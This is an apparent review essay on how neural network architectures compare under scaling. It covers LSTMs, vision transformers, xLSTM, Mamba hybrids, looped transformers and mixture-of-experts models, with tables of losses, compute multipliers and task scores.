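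Data on released models make it hard to tell a constant multiplier from a growing one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress by assuming that new methods shift the line relating capability to the logarithm of compute without changing its slope. Its appendix covers the case where the slope changes. Testing whether it does would require estimating how much capability improved at fixed compute budgets of very different sizes, which the paper leaves for future work.

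### How far to trust the LSTM result

The measured part of Gundlach and colleagues' result is much more secure than the factor of 3,360. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOPs and the transformer experiments at most 10^18, while the original estimates extended to 10^23. It calls this "heroically extrapolating" and adds that the difference in exponents might change with scale.

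Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total gain for 2023 depends on the exponents. When they changed the gap between the exponents by 25 percent in either direction and kept the loss at 10^16 FLOPs fixed, the gain ranged from 485 to 35,860, a factor of more than 70. When they kept the fitted constant fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to about 2 million, but this range overstates the uncertainty because it includes curves that no longer match the measured losses. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain throughout, so their importance is less uncertain than the total. Changing the assumed floor to values between 1.6 and 2.2 had much less effect.

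The statistical error on each exponent is at most 0.001, but it measures only how well a line fits these particular networks. A different choice of LSTM could change the slope by much more.

The LSTMs had one layer at every size, while the transformers became deeper as they became wider. Gundlach and colleagues checked the choice of one layer by training two-layer LSTMs, which did worse at every budget they tested. This is good evidence that one layer was right for small networks, but deeper LSTMs might still do better at larger budgets, in which case the true LSTM frontier would be steeper than the measured one.

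The way the LSTMs were trained may also have held them back. All the networks read texts of 128 tokens, but the LSTMs' gradients went back through at most 32 tokens at a time, which gave them less opportunity to learn connections over longer distances. Many of the settings came from a 2017 study of much smaller datasets. Gundlach and colleagues updated some of them, and switching off dropout alone lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. They acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap or even change the exponents, and note that researchers have spent years working out how to scale transformers but have published little on scaling LSTMs.

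Their frontiers also use points from whole learning curves. Many of these points were recorded before the learning-rate schedule finished, so they overstate the loss that a finished schedule would reach with the same compute. If the overstatement is larger for one architecture, it could change both the multiplier and its growth.

Gundlach and colleagues cite some independent support for the direction of the result. A 2021 study by Droppo and Elibol found that transformers also had a larger exponent than LSTMs on speech. But they also cite other studies that compared architectures and found little difference in exponents, including one that tested mixed LSTM–transformer designs. It is reasonable to conclude that the transformer's lead grew over the budgets Gundlach and colleagues tested, but its size at 10^23 FLOPs remains a rough guess because nobody has trained an LSTM with anything like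 that much compute.

### Other multipliers that change with scale

The multiplier for mixture-of-experts models may also grow with compute. Gundlach and colleagues set it at a constant 2, based on earlier papers. Forethought points to two later studies that found larger gains over ordinary transformers, one of 7 times at 10^22 FLOPs and the other of 20 times at 10^20. The sizes differ, but in both studies the gain grows with compute. If these studies are right, the reconstruction underestimates both the gain from mixture-of-experts models and how much of the total gain depends on scale.

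Other gains shrink or reverse as compute grows. Forethought describes a study in which filtering the training data helped at small compute budgets but hurt at large enough ones, where using all the data worked best. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* raises the same possibility about its own multiplier of 12. Small models can't absorb much, so they benefit from carefully chosen text, but large ones may do better with more text of lower average quality. By contrast, the paper suggests that its multiplier of 3.7 for model recipes may be too low for large models, since some of the newer techniques were designed to keep large training runs stable.

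It is also unclear why many of the important gains have been larger at large budgets. Good ideas may naturally be like this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation, that researchers found ideas that work well at large scale because they were increasing compute at the time. If compute stopped growing, they might find ways to make better use of small training runs, as some university researchers already do. If so, the growing multipliers of the past decade partly reflect what researchers were looking for, and are a poor guide to what people would discover with a fixed budget.

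## Which architectures have been shown to dominate others?

Most claims of dominance since Hernandez and Brown's paper have involved the transformer, first as the new architecture and later as the standard against which new ones were compared. The comparison with the LSTM is the most one-sided, because the transformer's lead grew over the whole range that Gundlach and colleagues tested. In the other comparisons, the result depends much more on which version of the losing architecture the researchers trained.

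### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and processes them the way a language model processes tokens. Convolutional networks have useful built-in assumptions about images, such as that nearby pixels are related and that an object looks the same wherever it appears, but a vision transformer has to learn most of this from data.

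Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) wrote in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* that vision transformers "dominate ResNets on the performance/compute trade-off". They trained seven ResNets, six vision transformers and five hybrids on 303 million labelled images, using between 5.0 × 10^19 and 4.3 × 10^21 FLOPs per network. In the hybrids, a transformer processes the output of a ResNet. They then fine-tuned and tested each network on smaller datasets. The transformers matched the ResNets' average accuracy across five datasets with about 2 to 4 times less training compute.

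One exception doesn't show up in the average. The table gives some of the networks' accuracy on ImageNet, first with the original test labels and then with a corrected set.

| Network | Training compute | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, ViT-B/32 | 5.5 × 10^19 FLOPs | 80.7% | 86.3% |
| ResNet101x1 | 9.6 × 10^19 FLOPs | 80.7% | 87.1% |
| Transformer, ViT-L/32 | 2.0 × 10^20 FLOPs | 84.4% | 88.3% |
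| ResNet152x2 | 5.6 × 10^20 FLOPs | 85.0% | 89.7% |
| Transformer, ViT-L/16 | 7.8 × 10^20 FLOPs | 86.3% | 89.4% |
| Transformer, ViT-L/16, trained for longer | 1.6 × 10^21 FLOPs | 87.1% | 90.0% |
| ResNet200x3 | 3.3 × 10^21 FLOPs | 87.2% | 90.2% |
| Transformer, ViT-H/14 | 4.3 × 10^21 FLOPs | 88.1% | 90.4% |

With the original labels, the smallest transformer matches a ResNet that used 1.7 times as much compute, and the longer ViT-L/16 run comes within 0.1 points of one that used 2.1 times as much. With the corrected labels, a ResNet trained with 5.6 × 10^20 FLOPs beats a transformer trained with 7.8 × 10^20, by only 0.3 points, but repeated fine-tuning of the larger transformers changed this score by no more than about 0.05. The transformers therefore dominate on the average score, but not on every dataset in it.

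The vision transformer's lead also depended on the amount of data. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained on only 9 million of the images, a vision transformer did much worse than a ResNet that used similar compute, but it did better with 90 million or more. The compute plot comes from networks trained on plenty of data, so it could mislead a reader with a small dataset.

Hybrids were slightly ahead at small budgets. One reached 84.9 percent on the original labels with 1.1 × 10^20 FLOPs, while the pure transformer in the table scored lower with nearly twice the compute. At about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOPs, hybrids and pure transformers both reached 87.1 percent. This surprised Dosovitskiy and colleagues, who had expected convolutions to help at every size.

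ResNet was already five years old when Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested it, but they updated its normalization and trained it with Adam, which gave higher average accuracy than the usual optimizer in a test on two ResNets. However, they trained most networks for 7 epochs, and their ResNets scored lower than in earlier work that had used 30.

Three years later, in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) objected that many papers had compared vision transformers with weak convolutional networks, usually the original ResNet. They trained NFNets, a newer convolutional family, on about 4 billion labelled images. They tuned the learning rate separately for each length of training and gave every run its own complete schedule. Their training budgets ranged from 400 to 110,000 core-hours on TPU-v4 chips, Google's hardware for training neural networks.

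The largest NFNet, a convolutional network, reached 90.3 percent accuracy on ImageNet after 110,000 core-hours. Two published vision transformers had reached 90.2 and 90.3 percent, and Smith and colleagues estimate that training them on the same chips would take 120,000 and 130,000 core-hours. They concluded that there was no strong evidence that vision transformers outperform convolutional networks in a fair comparison.

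This undermines the broad claim that vision transformers dominate convolutional networks, but it doesn't show that the two tie at every budget. The comparison includes only three transformers, all near the top of the range, taken from other papers and trained on a slightly different dataset. The budget is also measured in hours rather than FLOPs, and the NFNets were designed for the TPU-v4. On the older TPU-v3, the largest NFNet would take about 250,000 core-hours (the paper prints 250, apparently an error), compared with 210,000 and 230,000 for the two transformers. This reverses the order on the TPU-v4, although the gaps are small on both chips.

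NFNets differ from ResNets in both design and training, so Smith and colleagues' result can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training recipe. Better evidence that the recipe matters comes from work that kept the ResNet design. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a review of efficient designs, notes that later researchers trained ResNets with modern procedures and got accuracy similar to that of vision transformers. Dosovitskiy and colleagues' measurements may still hold for ResNets trained as theirs were, but they don't carry over to the compute-optimal frontier of convolutional networks.

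More recent work suggests that the answer also depends on the task. *nnFoundation* (2026) describes networks trained on three-dimensional medical scans, starting with 630,000 public ones. Convolutional networks were stronger on local tasks, and transformers on tasks that involve the whole image. Larger transformers performed substantially better, but larger convolutional networks brought no consistent benefit, so the project ended up with a small convolutional network and a large transformer. This agrees with the older belief that transformers gain more from scale, but it doesn't show which architecture is better at equal compute. A convolutional network that is already good when small may still be the better choice when compute is limited.

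### xLSTM and the transformer

The transformer has been the standard design in language modelling for years. Most alternatives are designed to avoid attention, which compares each token with earlier ones and so takes more compute per token as texts get longer. xLSTM, a successor to the LSTM, instead keeps a memory of fixed size, so its compute per token stays constant. Unlike the LSTM, it can process the tokens of a training text in parallel.

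*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compares 380 xLSTMs with 292 transformers. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters and were trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. Training compute ranged from 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOPs, a factor of about 30,000. The paper reports that xLSTM is "strictly dominant" over this range, with a lower loss than the transformer at every compute budget.

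The plot behind this claim uses 66 of the 672 runs. In these runs, Beck and colleagues trained networks of fixed sizes on 22 to 2,200 tokens per parameter, then connected the best points for each design. Most of the other runs belong to IsoFLOP sweeps, which at the standard text length covered five budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^20 FLOPs. xLSTM also had the lower loss in these sweeps, and in those with shorter and longer texts. Dominance is therefore better supported in the lower part of the compute range, because the evidence above 6 × 10^20 FLOPs comes from the 66 runs alone.

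Beck and colleagues suggest that xLSTMs reach a lower loss than transformers at a fixed budget because the best xLSTM is larger, not because it learns more with each parameter. When they plotted the best network at each budget by size and loss, the xLSTMs and transformers fell close to a single line, so networks of equal size reached about the same loss. But an xLSTM takes less compute per token than a transformer of the same size, so the best xLSTM at a given budget is larger than the best transformer, while both train on a similar number of tokens.

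The sweeps with different text lengths fit this explanation. The best transformer for a given amount of compute became much smaller as texts grew from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, because comparing tokens with each other used more of the compute. The best xLSTM barely changed in size, and its advantage grew with text length. The main comparison used texts of 8,192 tokens, so xLSTM's lead would be smaller with shorter texts.

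The explanation also implies that xLSTM's lead should shrink as networks get larger. At a fixed text length, a wider transformer spends a smaller share of its compute comparing tokens, which leaves less for xLSTM to save. The fitted exponents also suggest a shrinking lead. Beck and colleagues fitted both designs at five ratios of tokens to parameters, and the transformer's exponent was slightly larger at each, for example 0.050 against 0.047 at 22 tokens per parameter. If those differences are real, the compute multiplier falls by about 5 to 14 percent with each tenfold increase in compute. The differences are small enough to be partly rounding and noise, but they give no reason to expect xLSTM's lead to grow at a fixed text length.

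A bigger limitation is that the baseline transformer followed Llama 2, Meta's 2023 design, with full attention in every layer. Many newer transformers, such as OLMo3, attend to only the last few thousand tokens in most of their layers. This saves some of the same compute that xLSTM saves, so a newer transformer would probably have been closer to xLSTM.

Both designs also used a training recipe adapted from an earlier 7-billion-parameter xLSTM. Beck and colleagues tuned the learning rate for selected network sizes but kept the other optimizer settings the same, which may favor xLSTM. Three of the five authors work at NXAI, the company that publishes xLSTM's code. The result may still be right, and the number of runs is unusually large for an architecture comparison, but an independent test with a newer transformer would be more informative than further runs of the same kind.

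Other recurrent designs have had mixed results. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) compares a transformer with RWKV, another recurrent language model, with the learning rate tuned separately for each. The transformer performed better at all four compute budgets.

| Training compute | Transformer | RWKV |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^17 FLOPs | 3.195 | 3.363 |
| 10^18 FLOPs | 3.012 | 3.177 |
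| 3 × 10^18 FLOPs | 2.878 | 3.030 |
| 10^19 FLOPs | 2.671 | 2.835 |

By interpolation, RWKV needed about 2.6 to 3.4 times as much compute to match the transformer's first three losses. The two larger budgets fall within the range where xLSTM beat the transformer it was compared with. So a fixed-size memory alone does not make an architecture better at these budgets, and the result depends heavily on the details of the recurrent layer and the baseline.

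### Mixing attention with recurrent layers

A recurrent layer compresses all earlier text into a fixed amount of memory, so it is poor at looking up exact details from that text. Attention is good at this but needs a lot of compute. Hybrid language models use mostly recurrent layers with some attention.

Bae, Acun and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, compared two kinds of hybrid with three simpler designs. All had about a billion parameters and trained on texts of 8,192 tokens. One hybrid had an attention layer for roughly every five layers of Mamba, a widely used recurrent design, and the other used attention and Mamba side by side within some of its layers. The researchers, most of them at Meta, first trained every model on 60 billion tokens, then gave more tokens to the models that needed less compute per token, until each had used 4.5 × 10^20 FLOPs.

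| Design | Compute for 60 billion tokens | Loss after 60 billion tokens | Loss at 4.5 × 10^20 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 4.5 × 10^20 FLOPs | 2.750 | 2.750 |
| Mostly short-range attention | 3.8 × 10^20 FLOPs | 2.741 | 2.724 |
| Mamba | 3.7 × 10^20 FLOPs | 2.758 | 2.736 |
| Hybrid, separate layers | 3.7 × 10^20 FLOPs | 2.735 | 2.716 |
| Hybrid, side by side | 3.7 × 10^20 FLOPs | 2.728 | 2.709 |

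Mamba does worse than full attention when both are trained on the same number of tokens, but better when both use the same compute. The hybrids do better than full attention in both comparisons. About half of the side-by-side hybrid's 0.041 lead at equal compute is already present at equal tokens, and the other half comes from the extra tokens it can train on because it uses less compute per token.

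The transformer in the second row uses full attention in only 3 of its 16 layers and short-range attention in the rest. That change alone lowers the loss by 0.026 at equal compute. The hybrid with separate layers improves on this transformer by only 0.008, and the side-by-side hybrid by 0.015. A transformer can therefore get most of the hybrids' lead over the full-attention baseline by using full attention in fewer layers.

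These losses are for a single budget and a single size, so they don't establish dominance. Bae and colleagues also trained models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters at five budgets. They found that at a given budget, the best Mamba model is larger and trained on less data than the best transformer, with hybrids in between. Comparing every design at a billion parameters may therefore understate how well Mamba and the hybrids can perform.

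*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, is the most thorough test of a hybrid against a strong baseline. The team started from the institute's 7-billion-parameter transformer, Olmo 3, and replaced its short-range attention layers, which make up three quarters of the total, with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer that can overwrite parts of its memory. They slightly reduced some dimensions so that the two models had similar parameter counts and training speeds.

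The hybrid reached the same loss on web text as Olmo 3 with 35 percent fewer tokens and about 35 percent less compute, a compute multiplier of about 1.5. The full runs used nearly 6 trillion tokens, or roughly 2.4 × 10^23 FLOPs by the factor-of-6 estimate, far more than any other hybrid comparison described here. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Merrill and colleagues made a few other small changes to the training. But the same institute had put serious effort into developing the baseline, which already had low-compute attention layers, so the objection to xLSTM's baseline doesn't apply.

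They also ran a smaller study of how the lead changes with compute. They trained a transformer, a purely recurrent network and a hybrid at seven sizes, from 60 million to about a billion parameters, with five amounts of data for each size. They measured each model after its learning rate had fully decayed. The fitted frontiers for the hybrid and the purely recurrent network both lay below the transformer's.

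The fits are too uncertain to show how far the hybrid's lead extends. At 10^22 FLOPs, about ten times the largest run in the study, the projected loss is 2.267 for the hybrid and 2.308 for the transformer. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 0.14 in the hybrid's favor to 0.06 in the transformer's. The same fits predicted a loss of 2.05 for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which reached 2.02. That error is nearly as large as the projected lead. The 7-billion-parameter hybrid is better evidence that the lead persists, because it is a trained model rather than a projection.

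Merrill and colleagues got a clearer result by assuming that all three designs have the same exponents. The constant for the loss due to limited data was then 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the intervals did not overlap. With the shared exponent of 0.22, the transformer needs about 1.8 times as much data as the hybrid to reduce this part of the loss to the same level. The separately fitted exponents were statistically indistinguishable, so the assumption is reasonable, but it rules out the crossing that different exponents would cause.

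Merrill and colleagues' explanation for the hybrids' lead differs from the one for xLSTM. They proved that hybrids of attention and Gated DeltaNet layers can represent some computations that neither type of layer can represent alone, including some related to running computer code. If language consists of many separate skills, a network that can represent more of them should learn more from the same text. This would explain why hybrids need fewer training tokens, which using less compute per token cannot explain. They present this explanation as a hypothesis for others to test.

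Not every hybrid learns more per token than a transformer. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) compared seven architectures and found that the hybrids' loss curves nearly coincided with that of full attention at every amount of training data. It plotted loss against tokens rather than FLOPs, so hybrids whose layers use less compute would still reach about the same loss with fewer FLOPs. Hybrids have usually matched or beaten transformers at equal compute, though their advantage is smaller when the transformer already uses attention sparingly. The Qwen3.5 hybrid's lead over OLMo3 at all five of Wang and colleagues' budgets fits this pattern.

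### Looping and growing a transformer

A looped, or recursive, transformer keeps the transformer's layers but sends each token through the same block of them several times. This makes the network deeper without adding parameters, but each pass still takes compute.

At equal compute, looping an ordinary transformer seems to make it worse. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) fitted separate frontiers for networks with different numbers of passes, at budgets up to about 2 × 10^19 FLOPs, and found that more passes gave a higher loss. In the fitted law, running a block r times is equivalent to having only r^0.46 separate blocks, so two passes use as much compute as two blocks but are equivalent to about 1.4.

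Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, divided a transformer into an opening section, a core and a closing section, and got better results by increasing the number of passes through the core during training. Training starts with two passes and switches to four between halfway and four fifths of the way through. In the best version, each pass has its own parameters, so the switch copies the trained core and the copies then learn separately. Early training takes less compute because the network is shallow, and the extra depth is added when the network can make more use of it.

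They also added a "boundary operator". Before each pass through the core and before the closing section, it rescales the running total of the layers' outputs and adds back the output of the opening section. Without this, the total grows as it moves through a deep network, and each new layer changes it by a smaller proportion.

Chen and colleagues trained eight variants at budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs, tuning the settings separately for each. The table gives the compute multiplier over an ordinary transformer.

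| Variant | Multiplier at 10^18 FLOPs | Multiplier at 10^20 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper network | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Boundary operator | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Deeper network with boundary operator | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| The same, grown during training | 1.30 | 1.55 |

Extra depth alone helps by the same factor at every budget, while the boundary operator and growth help more at larger budgets, which implies a larger exponent. Chen and colleagues think this is because the best network for a budget gets deeper as the budget grows, so more layers would otherwise have their effect wasted. Growth accounts for only part of the 1.55. Its multiplier over the same network without growth is 1.09 at the smallest budget and 1.16 at the largest.

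Sharing parameters between passes contributed little. A network with two looped passes needed 6 to 8 percent more compute than one with two separate passes, which puts its multiplier over the ordinary transformer at about 1.10 to 1.26. The boundary operator achieves almost exactly the same multiplier without looping, which may explain why looping looked better here than in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, though the two studies also divided the layers differently.

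The boundary operator's advantage in the exponent depended on tuning. When Chen and colleagues used the ordinary transformer's settings to train the network with the operator, its loss rose by 0.008 at one of the smaller sizes, and that advantage disappeared. A researcher who compared the two designs with identical settings would have concluded that the operator's benefit doesn't grow with scale.

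To check the extrapolation, they trained a grown model with 7.4 billion parameters using 1.2 × 10^21 FLOPs, eight times the largest budget used in the fit. Its loss was 0.03 lower than predicted. They estimate that an ordinary transformer would need 1.8 times as much compute to match this loss, and that this multiplier would reach 2.7 at 10^25 FLOPs.

Both figures rely on extrapolating from ordinary transformers trained with at most about 10^20 FLOPs. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 did better than its own extrapolated curve, and an ordinary transformer might have done the same here. The projection to 10^25 FLOPs also takes a fit that covers two orders of magnitude and extends it by another five. A rise from 1.6 at 10^20 FLOPs to 2.7 at 10^25 requires the two exponents to differ by only about 5 percent, and all the fits use the floor estimated for the ordinary transformer. If the grown model's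 true floor is slightly different, the projection would change too.

Chen and colleagues also note that the 7.4-billion-parameter model matched a version of GPT-3 on a set of benchmarks with about 20 times less compute. They call the figure indicative only, and it is weak evidence about architecture because GPT-3 dates from 2020 and was trained on different data.

Looping is more useful when data is scarce. In another experiment, which trained networks for ten epochs on the same 100 million tokens, larger networks began to overfit, learning the training text too specifically. Adding passes increased the depth without adding parameters that could overfit. The best number of passes rose from about one to seven as compute grew, and looping used 2.2 times less compute to match the best result from larger networks, even after those networks had been tuned to limit overfitting. As with vision transformers,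 the better design depends on whether there is enough fresh data.

Looping also works better in mixture-of-experts models, according to *SMELT* (2026), from ByteDance Seed, Tsinghua University and others. The looped model runs the middle half of its layers twice. The researchers made the network narrower to keep the compute per token nearly the same, then added experts to restore the lost parameters. In one pair, the width fell from 1,280 to 1,056 and the number of experts per layer rose from 192 to 288. The two designs also needed nearly the same amount of memory for earlier tokens when generating text.

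The looped model had a lower loss than the baseline in all 16 matched pairs, which included models with up to 54 billion parameters. The scaling fit used the 12 pairs that were true mixture-of-experts models, with training budgets from 1.3 × 10^19 to 2.2 × 10^21 FLOPs. Depending on how many experts were inactive, the looped model saved 7 to 10 percent of the compute at 10^20 FLOPs and 15 to 18 percent at 10^21, which correspond to compute multipliers of roughly 1.1 and 1.2. The fitted exponents were 0.250 for the looped model and 0.237 for the baseline.

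The baseline was reasonably strong, since the researchers tried four depths for it and used the best. But they trained each configuration only once, and some of their smaller tests suggest that two runs can differ by nearly 0.01 by chance. In one of those tests, the looped model led by 0.019. The looped model won all sixteen comparisons, which would be very unlikely if the designs were equal, so its lead is convincing. It is less certain that the lead grows. At 10^22 FLOPs, the estimated savings are 20 to 24 percent, but two of the three intervals extend down to zero.

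### Other changes to the transformer

A third group of designs changes the residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) proposes one such design and compares it with an ordinary transformer and two other recent proposals, AttnRes and mHC. The new design had the lowest loss at all four model sizes tested, and its fitted curve stayed below the others over their shared range of compute. Its compute multiplier over the ordinary transformer averaged 1.58 across the four sizes, compared with 1.35 for AttnRes and 1.30 for mHC. But the loss was measured on the training data, and the curves are not full compute-optimal frontiers because every method used the same number of tokens at each size.

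The largest gains come from mixture-of-experts models. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) found that they beat dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, at every budget tested. At the largest budget, 6.0 × 10^21 FLOPs, the multiplier reached 3.38. Bae and colleagues also found that adding experts to four of their designs, without changing the compute, lowered the loss by 0.08 to 0.09 in each, about twice their best hybrid's lead over full attention. However, a mixture-of-experts model stores several times as many parameters, and training compute doesn't account for the extra memory.

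Combining these changes may help less than their separate multipliers suggest. After 60 billion tokens, Bae and colleagues' hybrid with separate layers was ahead of full attention by 0.015 when both models were dense, but by only 0.003 when both had experts. The hybrid still used 18 percent less compute, so it kept an advantage, but a smaller one than in the dense comparison.

*Rethinking Language Model Scaling* also measures the gain from a better training recipe. For dense transformers, a new version of the optimizer, with better rules for adjusting its settings as networks grow, gave a multiplier of 1.58 at the largest budget. That is as large as the multipliers for changed residual connections and for growth, and larger than the one for looped mixture-of-experts models. An untuned baseline could therefore produce any of these leads by itself. Chen and colleagues' result is less vulnerable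 to this problem because they tuned each variant separately. The threefold gain from experts is too large to be explained by a recipe difference of that size.

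## Does a lead in loss carry over to tasks?

Most of the leads in language modelling described so far, including xLSTM's over the transformer, are leads in loss. But people use language models to answer questions, summarize documents and write code. An architecture with a lower loss can be worse at some of these tasks, because loss is an average over all the tokens in a text. A model can predict most tokens from grammar, common phrases and general knowledge, and only a few require a particular ability, such as looking up a name that appeared several pages earlier.

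In an invented example, 2 percent of tokens repeat a detail from earlier in the text, and a model can predict them well only by looking up that detail.

| Architecture | Loss on ordinary tokens | Loss on lookup tokens | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 2.50 | 0.50 | 2.460 |
| W | 2.45 | 2.50 | 2.451 |

W has the lower average loss, but V usually finds the detail and W usually doesn't. V's loss of 0.5 on the detail means it gives the right token a probability of about 61 percent, while W's loss of 2.5 means about 8 percent. If this held at every budget, W would dominate V in loss but always be worse at looking things up.

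### Ten architectures and three sets of tasks

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) tested how well loss predicts task performance when the architecture changes. They trained over 100 models of ten architectures, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The architectures included the standard transformer, mixture-of-experts models, convolutional networks, and the Performer, which replaces attention with an approximation that takes less compute on long texts. They trained every model on English web text for 2^19 (about 524,000) steps, then fine-tuned it for 100,000 steps on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tests, and SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages.

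One of the competing architectures was the Evolved Transformer, a mixture of attention and convolutions produced by an automated search. The paper reports negative log perplexity, which is the loss with a minus sign, so the table reverses the sign to show loss. The table also lists compute for one forward pass, in the paper's units.

| Size | Standard, compute | Standard, loss | Evolved, compute | Evolved, loss |
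|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 1.21 | 2.47 | 1.31 | 2.45 |
| Small | 3.70 | 2.02 | 4.23 | 2.04 |
| Base | 11.4 | 1.75 | 10.2 | 1.79 |
| Large | 34.3 | 1.61 | 49.3 | 1.62 |
| XL | 63.8 | 1.49 | 71.3 | 1.55 |

The Evolved Transformer has a slightly lower loss than the standard transformer at the smallest size and a higher loss at all the others, so their curves cross when the models are matched by size. But the tiny Evolved Transformer also uses 8 percent more compute than the tiny standard model. Interpolating between the two smallest standard models gives a loss of about 2.44 at that compute, slightly better than the Evolved Transformer's 2.45, so the curves probably don't cross when plotted against compute. The Performer is better evidence that some designs gain less from scale. From the Base to the Large size, compute roughly triples for both the Performer and the standard transformer,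 but the Performer's loss falls by only 0.07, compared with 0.14 for the standard transformer.

The gap between loss and task performance is much larger. These five models have almost the same loss.

| Model | Loss | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer, Large | 1.61 | 86.4 | 78.3 | 88.6 |
| Evolved Transformer, Large | 1.62 | 86.2 | 77.1 | 88.0 |
| Switch Transformer (mixture of experts), XL | 1.62 | 84.0 | 75.2 | 87.5 |
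| Funnel Transformer, XL | 1.61 | 79.8 | 68.0 | 83.7 |
| MLP-Mixer, XL | 1.61 | 57.3 | 58.9 | 65.7 |

The Funnel Transformer shortens its representation of the text from layer to layer, and the MLP-Mixer reads the input using a simpler method than attention to mix tokens. Tay and colleagues suggest that SuperGLUE tasks generally require comparing parts of the input with each other, which convolutional networks, for example, are poorly equipped to do. Predicting ordinary web text may require much less of this comparison.

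Fine-tuning scores are noisy, and a gap of five points could be due to chance. Two transformer variants, both with a loss of 1.56, scored 74.3 and 79.7 on SuperGLUE, but the one that scored lower was ahead at the next size up. The Funnel Transformer's shortfall is more consistent. Even its Base model scored below the Small standard transformer, despite having a lower loss (1.83 versus 2.02).

The study's curves are not compute-optimal frontiers, mainly because every model trained for the same number of steps. The standard transformers range from 16 million to 2.9 billion parameters, and a compute-optimal comparison would choose the amount of data separately for each budget. Counting only the forward pass matters little, because total training compute is roughly proportional to it when the number of steps is fixed. Every architecture also used nearly the same recipe as T5, an earlier standard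 transformer, which may have put the others at a disadvantage. The study is therefore weak evidence about which frontiers cross. The comparison at equal loss is less vulnerable, because it doesn't depend on how much compute each model took to reach that loss.

### Evidence for a close relation

More recent work found that architecture makes little difference to the relation between pretraining loss and task loss. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used over 6,000 checkpoints, or saved copies of models at different points in training. They plotted each checkpoint's loss on ordinary text against its loss on the correct answers to test questions. The points followed a shifted power law:

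task loss = K × (pretraining loss − F₁)^κ + F₂,

where F₁ and F₂ are the floors of the two losses and K and κ are fitted constants. If architecture had no effect on this relation, transformers and Mamba models trained on the same data would lie on the same curve.

In six matched pairs, the transformer and the Mamba model had nearly the same average task loss, with differences of 0.02 to 0.18. Changing the training data affected task loss much more. One Mamba model had an average task loss of 3.88 after training on educational web pages and 4.75 after training on a more general web collection, although its average loss on ordinary text was almost the same, at 3.63 and 3.61.

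Mayilvahanan and colleagues' tests were too narrow to support their conclusion that designers can choose an architecture for training efficiency without affecting performance on tasks. The tests were short questions about common sense and general knowledge, and none required finding a detail in a long document. The researchers also measured loss only on the correct answer. That loss can improve without the model choosing the correct answer more often, because the wrong options may become more probable too.

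The result makes it reasonable to expect a lead in loss to help on many ordinary tests. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes a new architecture with a lower training loss than the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and an average task score 2.45 points higher after the first stage of training. But in the second stage, some runs had lower final losses and worse task scores, probably because the training data no longer resembled the tasks.

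Models with equal loss can score differently on tasks for reasons other than architecture. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), some models that differed only in weight decay had similar pretraining losses but performed differently on tasks. Researchers who compare architectures trained with different recipes could wrongly attribute such a difference to the architecture.

### Looking things up in the text

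Recall, the ability to use a detail from earlier in the text, is where recurrent models most clearly do worse than expected from their loss. Bae and colleagues trained five designs with a billion parameters each, using 4.5 × 10^20 FLOPs per design, then fine-tuned them on tasks that included summarizing government reports (GovReport) and answering questions (SQuAD and TriviaQA).

| Design | Loss | GovReport | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
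|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 2.750 | 20.6 | 54.7 | 51.9 |
| Mostly short-range attention | 2.724 | 18.9 | 48.6 | 52.0 |
| Mamba | 2.736 | 13.1 | 55.6 | 36.5 |
| Hybrid, separate layers | 2.716 | 19.6 | 54.9 | 51.7 |
| Hybrid, side by side | 2.709 | 20.8 | 55.4 | 51.0 |

Mamba has a lower loss than full attention and scores slightly higher on SQuAD, but does much worse on GovReport and TriviaQA. The hybrids also have a lower loss than full attention, and they roughly match it on all three tasks. The transformer with mostly short-range attention has a lower loss than full attention too, but does worse on GovReport and SQuAD.

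Allen-Zhu (*Physics of Language Models*, 2025) isolated recall with a simpler test. The model reads five sentences that each give a person's birth year, separated by unrelated Wikipedia text, and then must give the first person's year. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens, comparing transformers with three recurrent designs: Mamba, Gated DeltaNet and the simpler gated linear attention. The table shows accuracy for the largest models.

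| Unrelated tokens | Transformers | Recurrent models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | at least 99.1% | at least 99.1% |
| 500 | at least 99.5% | 94.9 to 98.2% |
| 2,000 | above 97% | at most 68.2% |
| 4,000 | 94.6% for the better one | at most 50.2% |

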